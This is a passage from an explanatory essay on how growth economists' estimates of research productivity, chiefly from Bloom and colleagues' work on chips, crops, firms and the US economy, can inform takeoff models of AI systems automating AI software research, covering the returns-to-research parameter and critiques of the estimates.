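# Research-productivity estimates from economics as a guide to returns in AI software

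## What does it mean that ideas get harder to find, and why does it matter for AI?

In growth economics, research productivity is the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the amount of research that went into it that year. Economists have measured it for computer chips, crops, medicines, individual firms and whole economies, and have found it falling in nearly every case. When they say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that keeping a technology improving at a steady pace takes more research every decade.

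Some researchers have recently begun using economists' estimates of research productivity to build takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI would progress once AI systems did much or all of AI research. These modelers need to know how much AI software improves each time research effort doubles. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more computing power: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools built around a model. The modelers cannot yet measure this improvement well, so they look to sectors where economists have already estimated research productivity. How much they can learn from those estimates depends on exactly what the economists measured.

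### From an identity to an equation

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as growth divided by research effort, so growth equals productivity times effort by definition. Suppose wheat yields grew 2% a year in both 1970 and 2000, while the number of researchers rose from one thousand to four thousand. Research productivity would then have fallen to a quarter of its 1970 level, whatever the reason.

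This identity relies on two conventions. The first is that research effort is usually measured as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Bloom and colleagues divide by the wage because wages and research budgets both rise as an economy grows. Without that step, productivity would seem to fall even if a constant number of researchers kept growth steady. The second convention sets a unit for ideas, which have no obvious one. Bloom and colleagues count anything that improves the technology by a given percentage as one idea, so a constant flow of ideas means constant exponential growth. They acknowledge that this definition is a convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

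The hypothesis they set out to test is that research productivity is constant. It comes from Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 and the many models that followed it, in which the growth rate is simply proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed research workforce then produces exponential growth for ever, and a subsidy that permanently adds researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that this prediction does not fit the record of the industrialized countries. In the United States, for instance, research effort has multiplied many times over since the 1930s while growth has stayed level or slowed. Jones proposed a modified version of Romer's model, and modelers of AI have taken over its central equation, often called the law of motion:

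growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

Here A is the level of the technology (for example, bushels per acre or transistors per chip), S is research effort during the year, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The two exponents are the economically important parameters.

β (beta) governs how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. Each time A doubles, the same research effort yields a growth rate lower by a factor of 2^β, so with β = 1 it yields half as much. Economists speak of "fishing out": people catch the easy ideas early. Some authors write φ for 1 − β, which is worth knowing when comparing papers.

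λ (lambda) governs how much of a doubling of simultaneous research turns into faster progress. With λ = 1, twice the researchers means twice the speed; with λ = 0.5 it means only 41% more. The name for this effect is "stepping on toes", and Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the intuition. A firm that doubles all its factories can at least make everything twice. A second research team that does the same work as the first has added nearly nothing, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth no more than one. Set β = 0 and λ = 1 and the equation becomes Romer's, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out.

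In an appendix to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why progress might follow a power law, in which each doubling of all the research ever done yields roughly the same number of doublings of the technology. They argue that researchers find easier ideas first, and that a typical idea improves a technology by some percentage rather than by some absolute amount. Progress should then follow a power law if the field also contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). As evidence, they cite experience curves, the regular fall in a product's cost with each doubling of the total quantity ever made. Such curves appear in shipbuilding and aerospace, and have held for decades for transistors and solar panels.

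This support is only suggestive, because an experience curve relates cost to production, and economists mostly attribute it to learning on the job, not to research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and they list the form of the equation among the assumptions that could overturn their analysis if wrong. The equation describes decades of steady growth alongside rising research effort fairly well, but an AI system doing its own research would take it far outside that range.

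### The returns to research

The law of motion has a useful property when growth is steady. Suppose that A grows at a constant rate g_A and research effort at a constant rate g_S. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A while S^λ grows at the rate λ·g_S, and the product stands still only if the two cancel:

β · g_A = λ · g_S, and therefore λ/β = g_A / g_S

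The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If research effort grows by 4% a year and the technology by 2%, r is 0.5; if effort grows by 5% and the technology by 10%, r is 2. The technology doubles r times each time research effort doubles. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly research, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. Most takeoff modelers use this second form.

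This makes r far easier to estimate than β or λ, since two growth rates are enough. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 rather than estimating it, partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented (and so worse paid) researchers, and partly because nobody agrees on a better value. They then obtain β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. With λ set to 1 and steady growth, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, so their β equals g_S/g_A, and r is 1 divided by their β. If they had set λ to 0.75, as they do in a robustness check on their productivity trends, the implied β would have been a quarter smaller and r would have been the same.

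The shortcut is accurate only when growth is steady. If research effort has recently sped up and the technology's growth rate is still rising in response, λ·g_S temporarily exceeds β·g_A, and the ratio of growth rates understates r. If the growth rate is falling, the ratio overstates r. Erdil and colleagues therefore call the method "naive" and suitable only for rough estimates.

### When the technology does the research

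In every sector that Bloom and colleagues studied, the researchers are people, and their number depends on budgets and wages, so nothing described so far bears on runaway progress. Takeoff modelers are interested in the software feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same.

Eth and Davidson introduce the idea with a toy case in which one AI system can do every task in software research and writes one paper a month. The papers make the software more efficient, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The first doubling takes two papers. How quickly later doublings come depends on how many papers each one takes, and the table shows two possibilities.

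| Doubling of efficiency | AI systems at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes three times as many | Months | Papers needed, if each takes one and a half times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers needed triples each round, the workforce only doubles, so each round takes half as long again as the one before and progress keeps slowing. When the number needed rises by only half, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each round takes three quarters as long as the last. Those rounds (2 months, 1.5, 1.1 and so on) add up to 8 months, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The dividing line is a requirement that exactly doubles (2 papers, then 4, then 8), in which case every round takes two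 months.

Each of these cases gives a value of r. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so in the fizzling case the technology doubles once for every 1.58 doublings of research, and r is 1/1.58, or 0.63. When research only has to grow by a factor of one and a half, that is about 0.58 of a doubling, so r is 1.71. On the dividing line, r is 1.

The algebra agrees. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* lets A stand for the number of human-equivalent hours of research that AI systems produce from a given amount of computation. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips c, research effort is S = c·A. Putting that into the law of motion gives

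growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, the exponent is negative and growth slows as the technology improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the equation's solution is a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. The threshold between slowing and accelerating growth is therefore r = λ/β = 1.

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on λ and β separately. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and the exponent λ − β is 0.2, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only about 7%. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the whole exponent on A in the equation for its absolute rate of change, 1 + λ − β.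 This quantity passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise differs from it. In the first example, it is 1.2 rather than 1.5.

The threshold determines whether growth accelerates, and accepting this doesn't require believing that growth will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will. He adds that real feedback comes in rounds, because each new system must be trained and tested before it can help with the next. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, growth can still be faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

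Software progress can still be fast when r is just below the threshold. In an example from Eth and Davidson with r = 0.7, the first doubling of software takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings improve software roughly thirtyfold in under a year. With r = 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and they keep getting shorter until progress reaches some limit.

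The derivation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that thinking is the only input. Epoch AI warns that if progress also needs large experiments, and better software does not make those much cheaper, the model overstates the case for acceleration. The second is that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Trammell finds this implausible for a workforce that explodes in size, because at any moment only so many researchers, human or not, can divide up a problem and combine their results. In Trammell's model, tools for working in parallel have to improve along with everything else. Falling below the conventional threshold of r = 1 still rules out an explosion, but exceeding it no longer guarantees one. If those tools lag, growth may accelerate more slowly or settle at a higher but constant rate.

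### Falling productivity and acceleration can go together

A feedback loop can speed up even if research productivity is falling everywhere. In the accelerating version of the toy case, the number of papers needed per doubling rises from 2 to 3 to 4.5, so each paper contributes less than the one before, and research productivity falls at every step. Progress still speeds up because the number of researchers rises faster than productivity falls.

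In the law of motion, research productivity falls whenever β is above zero and the technology is improving. Under the feedback loop, progress accelerates only if β is below λ. If β is between zero and λ, productivity falls while progress accelerates.

The speed of the decline doesn't indicate r either. Under steady growth, research productivity declines at exactly the rate at which research effort grows, so a steep decline may only mean that research effort grew quickly. Bloom and colleagues use this point to explain why chips show one of the quicker declines in productivity among their main cases, yet the lowest β of all those with diminishing returns. Demand for better chips was so strong that firms hired many more researchers, which pushed productivity down. The rate of decline in a headline figure such as "research productivity halves every thirteen years" must therefore be divided by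 the technology's growth rate before it can be compared with the threshold.

### Better corn does no research

An r above 1 has never caused explosive growth in an ordinary sector, and the equation does not predict that it would. A corn variety that yields twice as much does none of the work of breeding the next one. If the number of breeders is fixed, S is constant and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so growth slows for any β above zero. It slows even in a sector with an r of 5, though more gradually than in one with an r of 0.2. Exponential growth in such sectors has lasted because more research effort kept coming from outside.

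In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two situations by how much the flow of improvements rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. In an ordinary sector, it rises by 1 − β per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of more than 1%, and they report that the rise is well below that in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI adds a second route, since better algorithms make more capable systems and those systems find better algorithms. In the simplest case, with AI doing all the research, this route adds a further λ per cent, and the total of 1 − β + λ exceeds 1 exactly when r does. The finding that ordinary industries fall short of self-sustaining acceleration therefore shows only that their β is above zero, not that their r is below 1.

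Other technologies also feed back into their own research to some extent. Better chips run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes. In Jones's original account, better technology supports a larger population, some of whom become researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies loops that run through several research sectors and the wider economy. But these loops are partial or slow. For corn, r indicates whether yields would accelerate if the supply of plant breeders rose in proportion to the harvest, which does not happen in practice.

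Anyone who applies a sector's r to AI is therefore guessing that software gets harder to improve at about the same rate as the sector did, and assuming that AI supplies the research. The economists' data is relevant only to the guess about how fast software gets harder to improve.

### The yardstick

The value of r also depends on how one measures the technology. For example, one engineer might count the transistors per square centimetre of a chip, while another counts the transistors along a one-centimetre line on the same chip. The first number is the square of the second, so it grows twice as fast. The first engineer therefore gets an r twice as large from the same research.

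Replacing A with A^k multiplies the growth rate by k, divides β by k, leaves λ unchanged, and multiplies r by k. So for any sector with a positive r, some choices of k put r above 1 and others put it below.

Some choices of scale are clearly worse than others. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the law of motion only on a scale where exponentially growing effort would eventually produce exponential growth in A. This rule helps a researcher choose between a quantity and its logarithm. In computer chess, for example, developers of the Stockfish program record their gains in Elo points, a rating scale, and Epoch AI converts these into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. The rule does not determine k, since any positive power of an exponential is another exponential.

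Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised a similar objection to Bloom and colleagues. It granted that ideas get harder to find on the scale they used, but asked why that scale should be the benchmark. For crops or chips, the choice of scale has no deep justification. Farmers and statisticians happen to record bushels per acre, and Bloom and colleagues had already called their unit of ideas a convenient definition.

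For AI, the loop itself determines how to measure technology. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the level of technology, A, "has no natural units" and adds another exponent, η (eta), for how strongly research labour per chip responds to A. On a fixed stock of chips, research effort is then proportional to A^η, and the loop accelerates if λη/β exceeds 1. Measuring technology as A^k instead divides both η and β by k, so the ratio doesn't change. The right measure for this purpose is the one that makes η equal 1, so that doubling software means the same chips deliver twice as much research labour.

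Suppose a study finds r = 1.5 for training efficiency, meaning the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. If each doubling of training efficiency brings only half a doubling of research labour, the r that matters is 0.75 and the feedback loop dies out. If it brings two doublings, the r that matters is 3. Epoch AI gives this warning about some of its own estimates. Its computer-vision data concern training and its reinforcement-learning data concern the amount of experience a system needs, so whether r is above 1 means little for either. The same problem affects the estimates for economic sectors. Whether 1/β for wheat is above or below 1 depends on a unit that researchers chose without considering feedback loops.

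Research labour is a difficult measure to apply when AI systems get smarter and not merely cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it raises the cognitive output of AI by as much as doubling efficiency would. Ord thinks that models built on efficiency alone describe a "labour explosion" and give something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli doubts that capability can be converted into efficiency in this way, because that would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The doubt seems fair for tasks that a weaker system cannot do at all, however many copies run. In Tadepalli's own model, returns on efficiency above 1 are necessary but not sufficient, because the share of research tasks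 that AI can perform must also grow fast enough. The model's central estimate of those returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That is so close to the threshold that using a measure for which k is 0.9 instead of 1 would be enough to make progress fizzle out instead of accelerating.

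## What do semiconductors show?

Computer chips have by far the highest r of the technologies for which Bloom and colleagues report diminishing returns. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The exact figure depends on whose research one counts and how one measures progress, but r is well above 1 for all plausible choices.

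### How the economists measured Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat it as constant growth of 35% a year, continuously compounded, which means the number rises by 41% from one year to the next. They chose the transistor count over computing performance per watt or the cost of information technology because it is the original and most famous version of the law.

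"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that growth was steady and does not estimate it decade by decade. If Moore's law slowed towards the end of the period, as some engineers think, research productivity fell further than the paper reports. The same research would also have produced fewer doublings of density, so r would be lower.

Research effort took more work to measure. Bloom and colleagues collected research spending from the accounts of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world, then divided the total by the average earnings of American men with a college degree. Many of these companies also do research that has nothing to do with chips, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of each budget to include. They did this in two ways:

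- The broad count includes everything that specialist chip firms such as Intel spent on research. For conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, it includes only a share of spending equal to the share of the firm's patents that concern semiconductors.
- The narrow count applies the patent share to every firm, including the specialists. This makes a large difference for Intel, where semiconductors accounted for 75% of patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010.

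The early years are the most likely source of error. If the data left out firms that were important in 1971 and later faded, they would understate early research and overstate how fast research grew afterward. Bloom and colleagues therefore included companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel did only 0.4% of the research they counted for 1971.

### From an eighteenfold rise in effort to an r of 5

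On the broad count, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Density is assumed to have grown at a constant 35% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Dividing the growth rate of effort by that of density gives a β of about 0.2.

The same numbers give r, the number of density doublings per doubling of effort. Density that doubles every two years doubles 21.5 times in 43 years. An 18-fold increase in effort is 4.2 doublings, so r is about 5.2.

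The table shows the same calculation for other ways of counting research. In the rows with conglomerates "at half weight", research counts half as much if it was done by conglomerates or by some newer firms that focus on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions, since even their semiconductor research may have had little to do with Moore's law.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
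|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The Intel row is the least informative, because Intel was a tiny part of the industry in 1971 and one of its largest firms by 2014, so its budget grew far faster than the field's. Without that row, r lies between 4.6 and 7.2.

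The narrow count seems the better match for transistor density, because much of what Intel now spends goes to other things. But a firm's share of patents is only a rough guide to its share of spending, and a narrow count may leave out research that helped indirectly.

The choice of wage makes less difference. College graduates may have become less talented on average as more people attended college. If so, the wage of a researcher of constant quality rose faster than the data show. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with wages growing one percentage point faster each year. Research productivity in chips then falls by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%, which raises r to about 6.

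These calculations all set λ to 1. Setting it to 0.75 lowers β from 0.19 to 0.15 and leaves r at 5.2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the same value of λ for the whole economy, explains why a lower λ implies a lower β. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, some of the fall in productivity comes from crowding, and less of it comes from the technology becoming harder to improve. In a 2018 presentation, Bloom and colleagues make the related point that research effort has to double just as often to keep growth constant, whatever the value of λ.

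The value of λ does affect how quickly a feedback loop would accelerate. Suppose chips did all the research on better chips, and the amount of research they did rose in proportion to density. Each doubling of density would then raise its growth rate by about 75% if λ = 1, or by about 52% if λ = 0.75.

### Why productivity fell so fast

Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. Each time density doubled, research productivity fell by only about 13%. But density doubled every two years, and over 21.5 doublings these declines compounded to an 18-fold drop.

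In the American economy as a whole, research productivity falls by about 90% each time TFP (output per unit of combined labour and capital) doubles. Research productivity falls by about 5% a year, slightly slower than in semiconductors, but TFP grows by only about 1.5% a year, so it takes 46 years to double.

Research productivity in chips would have declined much more slowly if firms had expanded their research more slowly. Firms increased their research effort by nearly 7% a year. If they had increased it by 1% a year, the same β would eventually have given density growth of about 5% a year, with research productivity falling by just 1% a year. Moore's law would have been far slower, although chips would have been no harder to improve.

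### Other measures of progress in chips

Transistor density doesn't include what a chip costs to make. It doubles when a new generation of chips fits twice as many transistors in the same area, even if making them requires much more expensive machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the extra machinery, so it is a natural check on the result.

For this check, Bloom and colleagues smoothed TFP growth in American semiconductor manufacturing from 1975 to 2011 and compared it with research done five years earlier. They calculated the results with and without research by equipment makers, which belong to a separate industry. That research belongs in the count if chip firms pay less for new equipment than it is worth to them, because part of the equipment makers' progress then appears as TFP growth in chip manufacturing.

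Research productivity still falls when Bloom and colleagues measure output by TFP. In their 2018 presentation, they report an 11-fold decline on the broad count of research (5.6% a year) and a fivefold decline on the narrow count (3.2% a year). The online appendix gives a β of 0.3 for semiconductor TFP, but it uses the alternative wage series, which make research effort grow about one percentage point more slowly. These results imply that TFP grew by roughly 15% a year, less than half as fast as density. With the original wages, β is therefore a little under 0.4 on the broad count (an r of about 2.7) and about 0.2 on the narrow count (an r of about 4.7).

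Switching from density to TFP roughly halves r on the broad count because TFP grows more slowly, as the general rule about yardsticks predicts. The research is largely the same, and chips have not become harder to improve.

Another measure is the cost of a transistor. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that advances in manufacturing cut this cost by 20 to 30% a year on average. This means the number of transistors per dollar of manufacturing grew by about 22 to 36% a year, continuously compounded. If research effort grew by 6.8% a year over the same period, r was between 3.3 and 5.2.

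To model AI systems that design better chips, it helps to know how much computation a dollar buys, since that determines how much machine research a budget can pay for. In a 2023 report on AI takeoff, Davidson estimated r for graphics chips, which most AI systems run on. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives Davidson's central estimate as about 5.2 for 2006–2022, with a range from about 4.3 to 7.1.

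This estimate is close to the one from Moore's law, even though it uses a different measure of output and covers a later period. But it is not fully independent evidence, because graphics chips improved partly through the same advances in transistors.

The *GATE* model takes its hardware returns from Davidson but allows for much more uncertainty. It combines an r of 5.2 with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of about 0.077, then lets β be roughly ten times higher or lower. With λ held at 0.4, this means r can range from about 0.5 to 52. The model also assumes that the world spends $100 billion a year on hardware research, and allows three orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the constant that sets the overall scale of progress. The historical record supports an r of about 5 more firmly than this range suggests, but a modeler has to guess whether future chip research will be as productive.

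### Could the estimate be badly wrong?

This estimate of r may be too high, because chip firms also benefit from research that none of these counts include, such as advances in materials science made elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues note that such outside research raises measured research productivity, so it can't explain why productivity fell. If its contribution grew over time, productivity would have fallen faster without it. In that case, chips are harder to improve than a β of 0.2 implies, and r is below 5.

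Critics have mostly argued for errors in the opposite direction. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how four assumptions could reverse the finding of falling productivity:

1. Count only semiconductor research, as the narrow count does. The rise in effort shrinks from 18-fold to eightfold.
2. Suppose that half of the remaining research now concerns other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. The rise shrinks to fourfold.
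3. Suppose that the most gifted engineers have moved to software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas. Effort has then not risen at all.
4. Suppose that ageing, bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to find ideas and get them into production. Effective effort has then halved.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise. They think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed to double density stayed constant.

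Each of these adjustments would raise r. An eightfold rise in effort gives an r of 7.2, and a fourfold rise gives 10.8. If effort did not rise at all, chips did not become harder to improve and r has no upper limit. So if the criticism is right, chips were easier to improve than Bloom and colleagues found.

The later steps are much weaker than the first. For the third, Guzey and colleagues suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th. They estimate the resulting loss of ideas from studies that followed mathematically gifted young people. In those studies, the very top group was about six times as likely to obtain a patent as a group slightly below it. Dividing research spending by wages already corrects for some loss of talent. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay scales are compressed, and that Bloom and colleagues give no evidence that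 pay tracks talent closely enough. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a fourfold loss.

The fourth step changes what the calculation measures. Bureaucracy may well slow research down, but a firm that gets less out of its researchers still employs them. AI researchers might not work in firms like those, so it would help when forecasting AI to know how much of the decline in productivity came from slower firms, but the chip data can't be used to separate the two causes.

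### Does an idea add a percentage or a fixed number?

Guzey and colleagues also object to the conventional assumption that each idea improves a technology by a given percentage. The assumption fits one of their examples, a design that needs 10% fewer components per transistor and so lets engineers fit 11% more transistors on a chip, however many it already has. But they think other kinds of idea are just as plausible. A thinner alloy on one side of each transistor might add a fixed number of transistors, and another improvement might help less as chips become more crowded.

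The headline fall in research productivity becomes a rise if each idea is assumed to add a fixed number of transistors rather than a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculate that engineers were adding transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold on the fixed-number assumption but fell 18-fold on the fixed-percentage one. The historical curve alone can't show which assumption is right, because exponential growth can come from either a constant flow of ideas that each add a fixed percentage or a growing flow of ideas that each add a fixed number.

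In a reply that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They said they studied exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and that sustaining it appears to require exponentially growing research. They added that anyone who rejects their finding for chips would have to believe that the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They also argued that if some technologies grow only linearly while research grows exponentially, their case is stronger.

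Bloom and colleagues' reply succeeds for the question they say they are asking, which is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the form of an idea is irrelevant to that question. Their objection has more force against the popular version of the claim, in which "ideas" has its everyday meaning.

A feedback model doesn't need to settle what an idea is. Multiplying both sides of the law of motion by A turns the growth rate into the number of transistors added each year:

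transistors added per year = θ · A^(1−β) · S^λ

With λ = 1, each researcher's percentage contribution falls in proportion to A^β, while the number of transistors each researcher adds rises in proportion to A^(1−β). A 1.16-million-fold increase in A is about 20 doublings, slightly fewer than the 21.5 in the earlier calculation, so β is about 0.21. The percentage contribution therefore falls by a factor of 1.16 million^0.21, or roughly 18, while the number of transistors added rises by a factor of 1.16 million^0.79, or roughly 64,000. These apparently opposite findings express the same β in different units, and both give an r of about 4.8.

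A feedback model needs progress measured in percentages or doublings, because its research workforce grows in proportion to the technology. Suppose again that chips did all the research on chips, with λ = 1. If each unit of research always added the same number of transistors, β would be 1. Doubling the number of transistors would double the research, which would double the number added each year, so growth would be exponential with r exactly 1. If each unit of research always added the same percentage, β would be 0, and every doubling of density would double the growth rate. The record for chips lies between these cases, much closer to the second.

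## What do crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy show?

Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 5 for chips, and none of their other estimates comes close. For most crops, r is between 0.14 and 0.4. It is between 0.3 and 0.5 for American farming as a whole and for the American economy, and around 1 for individual firms. Medical research has also become less productive, but the medical data don't provide an estimate of r.

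As before, the table sets λ to 1, so r is 1/β.

| Technology and measure of output | Research counted | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistor density | Broad count | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Corn, yield per acre | Seeds | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
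| Soybeans, yield per acre | Seeds | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton, yield per acre | Seeds | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
| Wheat, yield per acre | Seeds | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat | Seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
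| American farming, TFP | American | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| American farming, TFP | Worldwide | 1980–2010 | −5.5% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| New drugs approved | Drug industry spending | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | none | none |
| Cancer, years of life saved | Papers / trials | 1975–2006 | −0.6% / −5.1% | none | none |
| Breast cancer, years of life saved | Papers / trials | 1975–2006 | −6.8% / −10.1% | none | none |
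| Heart disease, years of life saved | Papers / trials | 1968–2011 | −3.7% / −7.2% | none | none |
| Firms, sales | Firm's own | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, market value | Firm's own | Three decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, employment | Firm's own | Three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, sales per worker | Firm's own | Three decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| American economy, TFP | American | 1930s–2000s | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |

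The crop and firm figures are the same in the 2017 working paper and the 2020 article. The rows for farming as a whole and for the economy are based on the 2020 article. In its appendix, Bloom and colleagues report those results with wages growing one percentage point a year faster than in their main analysis, and removing that extra point gives the values shown here.

### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measure output for each crop as the average yield per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effect of weather, and take its growth over the following five years. The input is public and private American research spending on that crop, divided as usual by the wage of college graduates. The narrow count covers research on the seed itself, meaning cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broader count adds crop protection, such as new herbicides and pesticides. Neither includes research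 on farm machinery, management or storage.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, seed research rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and sixfold for wheat. Research productivity in corn fell by a factor of 52, more than research effort rose, because the growth of corn yields also slowed by more than half.

Adding crop protection research lowers β for every crop, because it grew more slowly than seed research. Effort on corn then rises only fivefold, and r goes from 0.14 to 0.22. In principle the broader count is the better match, because herbicides raise the harvest just as better seeds do. But it is also less reliable, because no direct data exist on how private firms divide crop protection spending among crops, and Bloom and colleagues had to average three indirect indicators.

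Cotton shows how unreliable a single series can be. On the broader count, effort rose only 1.7-fold while yield growth nearly tripled, so research productivity increased and the estimated β was −0.9. Taken literally, this would mean that every improvement in cotton makes the next one easier, and that a fixed number of researchers could drive yields to infinity in a finite time. More likely, something other than the research counted here moved the yields. Bloom and colleagues warn that yields also depend on pests, weather and farmers' choice of inputs, and that bad years lower yields much more than good years raise them.

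#### When growth is not steady

The two ways of calculating r, as 1/β and as a ratio of growth rates, agree only when growth is steady. For crops they can differ widely. For wheat on the broader count, effort grew by 1.7% a year and yields by about 0.9%, a ratio of roughly 0.5. But yield growth halved over the period, so research productivity fell by 3.3% a year, rather than the 1.7% that steady yield growth would have implied. That makes β 3.7 and r only 0.27.

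If the law of motion holds with λ = 1, the lower figure is correct. Research productivity is then θ · A^(−β), so its decline gives β whether or not growth is steady. But this assumes that yield growth slowed only because wheat became harder to improve. If it slowed for some other reason, such as a change in how farmers used fertilizer, the true value is closer to 0.5. For cotton with seed research alone, 1/β is 0.40, higher than the 0.23 ratio of growth rates, because yield growth sped up.

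#### Bushels or percentages

Guzey and colleagues object that crop yields have risen by roughly the same number of bushels each year, and ask why Bloom and colleagues nevertheless counted each idea as a percentage gain. That choice determined whether research productivity in chips had fallen or risen, but it matters much less for crops. If yields rise by the same number of bushels each year while research effort multiplies, each researcher adds fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage.

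As with transistors, the absolute amount that each researcher adds is proportional to A^(1−β) when λ = 1. That amount falls as the technology improves only if β is above 1, which is also the condition for r to be below 1. So if a growing research workforce produces only linear improvement, r must be below 1 on that scale. Corn yields, for example, rose by roughly three quarters between 1969 and 2009 while seed research rose 23-fold. If the yearly gain in bushels had been exactly constant, β would have been between 6 and 7, close to the 7.2 in the table. In every crop series except cotton on the broader count, each researcher added fewer bushels (or pounds) at the end than at the start.

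#### Research that takes decades to pay off

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) raise a different objection. They criticize Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers at work in about the same year, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over a long period and also depreciates.

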